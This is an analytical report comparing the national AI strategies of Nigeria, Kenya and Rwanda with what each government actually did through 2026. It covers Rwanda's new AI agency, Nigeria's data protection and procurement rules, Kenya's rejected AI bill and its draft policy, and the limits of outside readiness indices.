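Nigeria's draft mentions Bletchley in one sentence, as evidence that the country's AI efforts extend abroad. The next sentence says that Nigeria joined a US-led coalition to make AI "secure by design", which is about protecting systems from attack. The passage does not mention Seoul, although that summit took place three months before the draft came out. The draft does not assign any agency to share information on frontier models or help set thresholds. The final strategy also refers to Bletchley, according to Buza and Taha.

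Kenya had the most time to include the commitments, since its strategy came out ten months after the Seoul summit. Its governance projects include an AI diplomacy programme and international work on standards, and either could be used to pursue the commitments. The project descriptions mention neither summit and no threshold for severe risk, and the indicator is the number of "value-adding" partnerships.

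### Which risks should come first?

Many Nigerian commentators worry most about harms that are already happening or close. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, lists fake content that manipulates public opinion, surveillance without proper oversight, and wider inequality. *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy*, published by African Arguments, adds that AI may be in use before the policies to regulate it are ready. Its example is GovGuide Nigeria, an assistant that helps people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A Nigerian company built it with the communications ministry and Meta. A Hausa speaker who gets wrong advice from it about a benefit needs somewhere to complain now, whatever more capable models do later.

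Others stress dependence on foreign suppliers. David Adeoye Abodunrin, an AI governance specialist, warned of fragmented adoption, ethical exposure and "foreign dependence" at an event covered by BusinessDay. In *Nigeria's AI ambitions face risk without governance and security, say experts*, Akintaro (2025) reports a similar warning that AI without security standards could become a national vulnerability. A government that runs its services on a foreign model cannot easily inspect it, and the supplier can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.

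An opinion piece from PRNigeria (2025) puts the most severe risks first, arguing that unchecked AI could overpower humanity and that NITDA must act urgently. Much of its argument relies on the authority of well-known people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. It calls for governance strategies, ethical guidelines and regulation, which are largely what people worried about present harms also want.

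African countries that import their AI have good reason to take severe risks seriously without waiting until the continent builds its own frontier models, because they are already exposed to foreign ones. A criminal can use an American or Chinese model to attack a Kenyan bank, and a pandemic started with AI's help would spread across borders. Importing countries may also have weaker defences, and they have no direct say over how developers train and test the models.

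The usual reply is that Nigeria or Rwanda can do almost nothing about how a company in California trains a model, while both can make a hospital test its software. This is a strong reason for their regulators to focus on how AI is used at home, but a much weaker reason to stay out of summits and joint testing, which cost little and are among the few ways these governments can influence frontier developers.

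Most of the practical work serves both aims. A team that can test a triage tool in Hausa has many of the skills needed to check whether a general-purpose model gives dangerous instructions in Hausa. Incident reports, security audits and purchasing contracts that require suppliers to share test results would also help with both kinds of risk. The choice is harder when money is short. A national supercomputer or a locally built model might reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but would do little by itself to protect anyone from a dangerous model built elsewhere. A small testing team would cost far less, so it should probably come first.

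## What governments did afterwards, and what outside assessments show

By December 2026 Rwanda had set up a national AI agency. Kenya had a draft AI policy and a stalled AI bill, and Nigeria was regulating AI mainly through its data protection and purchasing rules. The national strategies had listed only one of these steps, Kenya's policy, as coming next.

### Rwanda replaced its AI office with an agency

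Rwanda planned to open the Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year, which ended in June 2024. iAfrica reports that the new agency takes over the work of an "AI Office" inside the ICT ministry, so an office did open. The report gives no opening date, so it is unclear whether the office opened on time.

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. According to the cabinet resolutions, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026), the agency will accelerate AI development, adoption, governance, innovation and investment. iAfrica also lists research, skills, ethics and international partnerships. The agency could therefore encourage a hospital to buy a triage tool and also judge whether the tool is good enough. An oversight unit with its own head and the freedom to publish critical findings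 would reduce this conflict of interest.

The first appointments do not suggest an oversight unit. allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) reports that on 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to lead operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The new head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme that helps developers bring AI tools into use. That experience is good preparation for spreading AI, and later appointments could still cover oversight.

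The reported mandate includes no power to inspect a system, fine a company or take a product off the market. The 2023 policy probably does not authorise RURA to act against systems that breach its ethics guidelines either, although iAfrica writes that it does. A cabinet policy cannot create an enforcement power by itself, and the policy's public summary gives RURA no such role. The 2021 data protection law therefore remains Rwanda's binding protection for patients.

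The most clearly documented funding is for AI adoption. The Scaling Hub has about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million) from partners such as the Gates Foundation. It supports tools for maternal diagnosis, medical supply forecasting and school assessment, among others. Because the money comes from partners, it does not show how much Rwanda's government is willing to spend from its own budget. The cabinet announcement includes no budget for the agency.

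### Nigeria added binding rules without an AI statute

Nigeria's draft proposed an independent regulator but did not identify a law that would create it. In June 2026 the country still had "no binding, AI-specific statute", Godwin Agaba Ochube wrote in an allAfrica opinion piece, *Nigeria: Ambition Without Architecture* (2026). Ochube argues that the Data Protection Act governs how data is handled but largely does not cover what AI systems do with it, such as profiling people or discriminating against them.

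That is slightly overstated, because the directive of September 2025 covers profiling and requires organisations to test AI before they deploy it. But if a digital lender's software recommended higher interest rates for people from one region, the lender would assess the risks of its own product, and no specialist AI regulator would check the result.

A pending Nigerian bill on the digital economy and electronic government would give regulators more power over AI. A 9 July headline in THISDAYLIVE, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), reported a prediction that the act was nearly finished. "Ready" could mean a final text, a vote or the president's signature. In September, African Arguments still described Nigeria as having yet to put its AI rules together, so the prediction was probably too optimistic.

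The government deployed AI without waiting for the law, unveiling the GovGuide assistant in May 2026. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which is part of NITDA, helped build it. NITDA also promotes AI and approves federal purchases of AI systems, so it has much the same conflict of interest as Rwanda's new agency.

Nigeria's draft put ethical principles first, but two binding measures, the purchasing rule and the data protection directive, took effect in 2025, before the planned ethics group existed. This change of order was reasonable because the Continental Strategy also advises governments to use existing laws first, and an agency with legal powers can act sooner than one that parliament has yet to create.

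Spending is harder to judge, because the draft's empty funding section leaves no original figure to compare with what the government later spent.

### Kenya's bill came before its policy

Kenya's government planned soft regulation before an AI Act, but a ministry's strategy does not bind parliament. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill departed from that order. It came out on 19 February 2026, less than 11 months after the strategy's launch and before the ministry had published a draft policy.

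Pressure also came from the High Court, which issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition, iAfrica reports. The petitioners argued that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened the rights to privacy and equality. The bill followed 13 days later, although drafting had probably started before the order.

Under the bill, an AI Commissioner would sort systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), a summary for senators, companies that supply a high-risk system and organisations that use one would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before deployment. They would also have to keep records, make the system's decisions explainable and protect it from attack.

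For the triage tool, the bill would have been a large improvement on Kenya's strategy. Healthcare is one of the bill's high-risk sectors, so both the hospital and its supplier would have had to complete the assessments. The Commissioner would have reviewed them because the hospital is public. A qualified person would have had to be able to override the tool's rankings. The duties would also have applied to county governments, and so to most public hospitals.

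The bill also includes a public register of high-risk systems, much like the one the African Union recommended.

The penalties are criminal, and a court could impose both a fine and a prison term:

| Offence in Kenya's bill | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a system of unacceptable risk | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) | Two years |
| Using a high-risk system without the required risk assessment or safeguards | 5 million shillings | Two years |
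| Skipping the assessment of effects on jobs, or breaking sandbox conditions | 5 million shillings | Two years |
| Unlawful public-sector use that harms people's rights or benefits | 5 million shillings | Two years |
| Harmful AI-generated content using someone's likeness without consent | 5 million shillings | Two years |
| Failing to disclose required information, or obstructing the Commissioner | 1 million shillings (about $7,800) | Six months |
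| Breaching ethics guidelines in a way that causes bias, discrimination or harm | 1 million shillings | Six months |

Company directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. The provision in the last row is the furthest from soft regulation, because the Commissioner would write the ethics guidelines and a harmful breach of them could lead to prison.

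The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October. Ngugi reports that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). Ngugi says Kenya's AI sector is largely made up of low-margin start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in the Senate's digest.

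The committee had a point, because the bill defines high risk largely by sector and includes agriculture. On a literal reading, an app that forecasts rain for farmers would be in the same class as software that ranks emergency patients. People at a two-person start-up could face prison for launching the app without an assessment, while a $39,000 fine would have little effect on a multinational.

Senators could fix both problems fairly simply by limiting the high-risk class to systems that make or shape important decisions about people, and by scaling fines to a company's revenue. The committee rejected the register and the public-sector assessments along with the rest of the bill, but senators could keep these parts, which would cost start-ups little.

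Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had recommended the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The bill had its first reading on 2 April, and the committee's report was due by 2 May. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament, still listed the bill at the second reading stage in August, with no recorded vote. A committee can only recommend, so the full Senate could still take up the bill.

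If senators follow the advice, Kenya will return to the order in its strategy. The second stage will also have to wait until the ministry finishes its policy, a condition the strategy lacked.

### Kenya's draft policy

The ministry began work on the policy in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026, according to *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026). The lead partner was KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, with support from the British High Commission, iAfrica reports. The ministry missed its deadline. It held a public consultation from 21 July to 4 August, according to *Kenya*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

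Two weeks is a short comment period for a policy that could affect most of the economy. *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy, also includes a form that asks people to quote the provision they want to change and supply the exact wording of their amendment. That is easy for a law firm but would be much harder for a nurse who has seen a triage tool make mistakes, although the nurse's experience might be more useful. The ministry did better with the 2025 strategy, when its partners held town halls and focus groups.

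The draft covers more than the strategy. According to Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans Kenya, it plans for incident reporting, complaints and appeals, protection for children, and rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Developers, suppliers and users could all share liability. For the triage tool, the supplier might pay for harm caused by software errors, while the hospital might pay if it ignored warnings or failed to train its staff.

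Incident reporting would also give Kenya a starting figure for its strategy's main ethics indicator, which it currently has no obvious way to calculate.

The draft's scope is harder to defend. It would cover foreign companies whose systems have "direct and foreseeable effects" in Kenya, and Issaias and Khaoma note that it does not clearly require a company to aim its product at Kenyans. A foreign developer who gives away a model might fall under the rules without knowing that anyone in Kenya uses it. Kenya could enforce the rules against a supplier that sells to a Nairobi hospital, for example through the contract, but it would struggle to enforce a judgment against a hobbyist in another country.

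The ministry also wants "critical" systems to run on computers inside Kenya. This would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it could exclude the most accurate triage tool if that tool runs only abroad. Officials should therefore define "critical" narrowly.

Issaias and Khaoma stress that the policy would not itself create legal duties, although it includes a plan for changing existing laws. The strategy's ethical impact assessment for public bodies therefore still needs a legal instrument to become binding.

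Kenya's government has begun to settle who is in charge of AI policy. On 30 June the cabinet set up a standing cabinet committee on AI to coordinate policy across government and oversee the development of governance frameworks, according to The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026). Ministers can settle disputes between departments, but Kenya still needs a separate body to inspect software.

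Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* dates the roadmap's release to 31 December 2025, nine months after the strategy's launch, and lists its status as "under deliberation". Buza and Taha, however, describe the roadmap as adopted alongside the strategy.

Kenya's strategy has by far the highest estimated cost of the three, at 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) over five years. Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, called this a budget, while The Standard wrote that the strategy requires the sum. The Standard's wording is safer, because a strategy cannot release money from the treasury. The figure is about 70 times the funding of Rwanda's Scaling Hub, but the comparison makes Kenya look better funded than it is, because Kenya's figure is an estimate of what the plan would cost, while Rwanda's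 is money from named partners.

### Nine promises against the record

| Country | Promise | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda | Open the Responsible AI Office by June 2024 | Changed | An office opened on an unknown date; an agency replaced it in 2026 |
| Rwanda | Carry out a five-year plan from 2023/24 | Late | In April 2026 the UN's development agency still recommended putting the plan into operation |
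| Rwanda | Issue new ethics guidelines every three years | Untraceable | The first version has no clear publication date, so the deadline is unclear too |
| Nigeria | Run the strategy from 2024 to 2028 | Changed | The final strategy runs from 2025 to 2029 |
| Nigeria | Set up an AI ethics expert group | Late | Buza and Taha still described it as an aim in 2026 |
| Nigeria | Give at least 70% of young workers AI-related skills | Untraceable | The draft's monitoring section is empty, so it has no method for counting them |
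| Kenya | Develop a national AI policy | Late | The ministry aimed for June 2026; in December a Senate committee was still waiting |
| Kenya | Use soft regulation before passing an AI Act | Kept so far | The committee advised the Senate to drop the bill |
| Kenya | Carry out a plan costing 152 billion shillings | Untraceable | The reported total is a cost, with no matching record of spending |

"Late" means something slightly different in each row. Kenya's ministry missed its own deadline. Nigeria's draft set no date for the ethics group, but the group was still only a plan two years after the draft appeared. Rwanda's five-year plan runs until mid-2028, so the government could still catch up.

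Kenya's promise is the only one in the table that a government has clearly kept, and keeping it only required that parliament not act. That is a poor record, though changing a promise can produce a better result than keeping it. A national agency with its own leadership can probably do more for Rwanda than a small office in a ministry, and Nigeria's data protection directive is stronger than the voluntary ethics principles that its draft put first.

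### What outside assessments can show

The most useful outside assessment of Rwanda is *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, which the United Nations Development Programme published in April 2026. It praises the country's data protection law and its 4G network, which covers over 95% of the territory. It also finds that Rwanda has too few advanced AI specialists, expensive computing and little long-term investment for start-ups, and that its regulators and public managers are still learning the basics of AI.

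UNDP also found that data remained fragmented across sectors, although Rwanda had produced a data sharing policy in 2025. This affects safety as well as growth, because a developer who can get records from only one hospital in Kigali cannot easily check whether a triage tool works for rural patients.

Nearly three years into Rwanda's five-year plan, UNDP's assessment still listed "operationalizing" the plan as a priority, along with guidelines for sectors such as health, finance and justice. It also recommended regular audits and risk assessments. Rwanda probably did not yet have any of these fully working, since UNDP was still recommending them.

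UNDP is not a neutral observer, however, because it runs Timbuktoo, a start-up programme with a health technology hub in Kigali that the assessment presents as one of Rwanda's strengths. The assessment's criticisms are therefore more convincing than its praise. It is also a short policy brief without scores, so readers cannot use it to rank Rwanda against Kenya or Nigeria, or to measure progress since 2023.

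In a February report, the International Science Council (2026), a global organisation of scientific bodies, calls Kenya's approach ambitious and notes the government's aim to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter. It lists several weaknesses, including a shortage of advanced experts, too little investment in local research, and gaps in data and regulation. Kenya's strategy identifies the same problems, so the passage is a good summary of the government's diagnosis but weak evidence that the diagnosis is right or that anyone has acted on it.

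Readiness indices can reward governments for publishing a strategy, so they may be less precise than they look. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, counts a national AI strategy in its Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2024 edition, a strategy was one of four equal parts of the government score, which made up a third of the total. Publishing one could therefore raise a country's score by up to about eight points out of 100, even if no official carried it out. Using the index to judge whether Kenya became better prepared after March 2025 requires removing that part of the score before comparing years. The consultancy has since changed its method, so scores from 2024 and later editions are not directly comparable either.

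The Global Index on Responsible AI is better suited to comparing what governments promised with what they did, because it scores government frameworks and government actions separately. A country with a good strategy and little activity should score high on frameworks and low on actions. The first edition came out in June 2024, before Nigeria's draft and Kenya's strategy, so it can serve as a baseline for those two countries but cannot show what their strategies achieved.

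Even a good index describes a country as a whole. It might record that Rwanda has an AI agency, or that Kenya requires impact assessments, without showing whether anyone tested the software in a particular hospital. To find that out, an assessor would have to pick a sample of public AI systems and ask each buyer for the test results.
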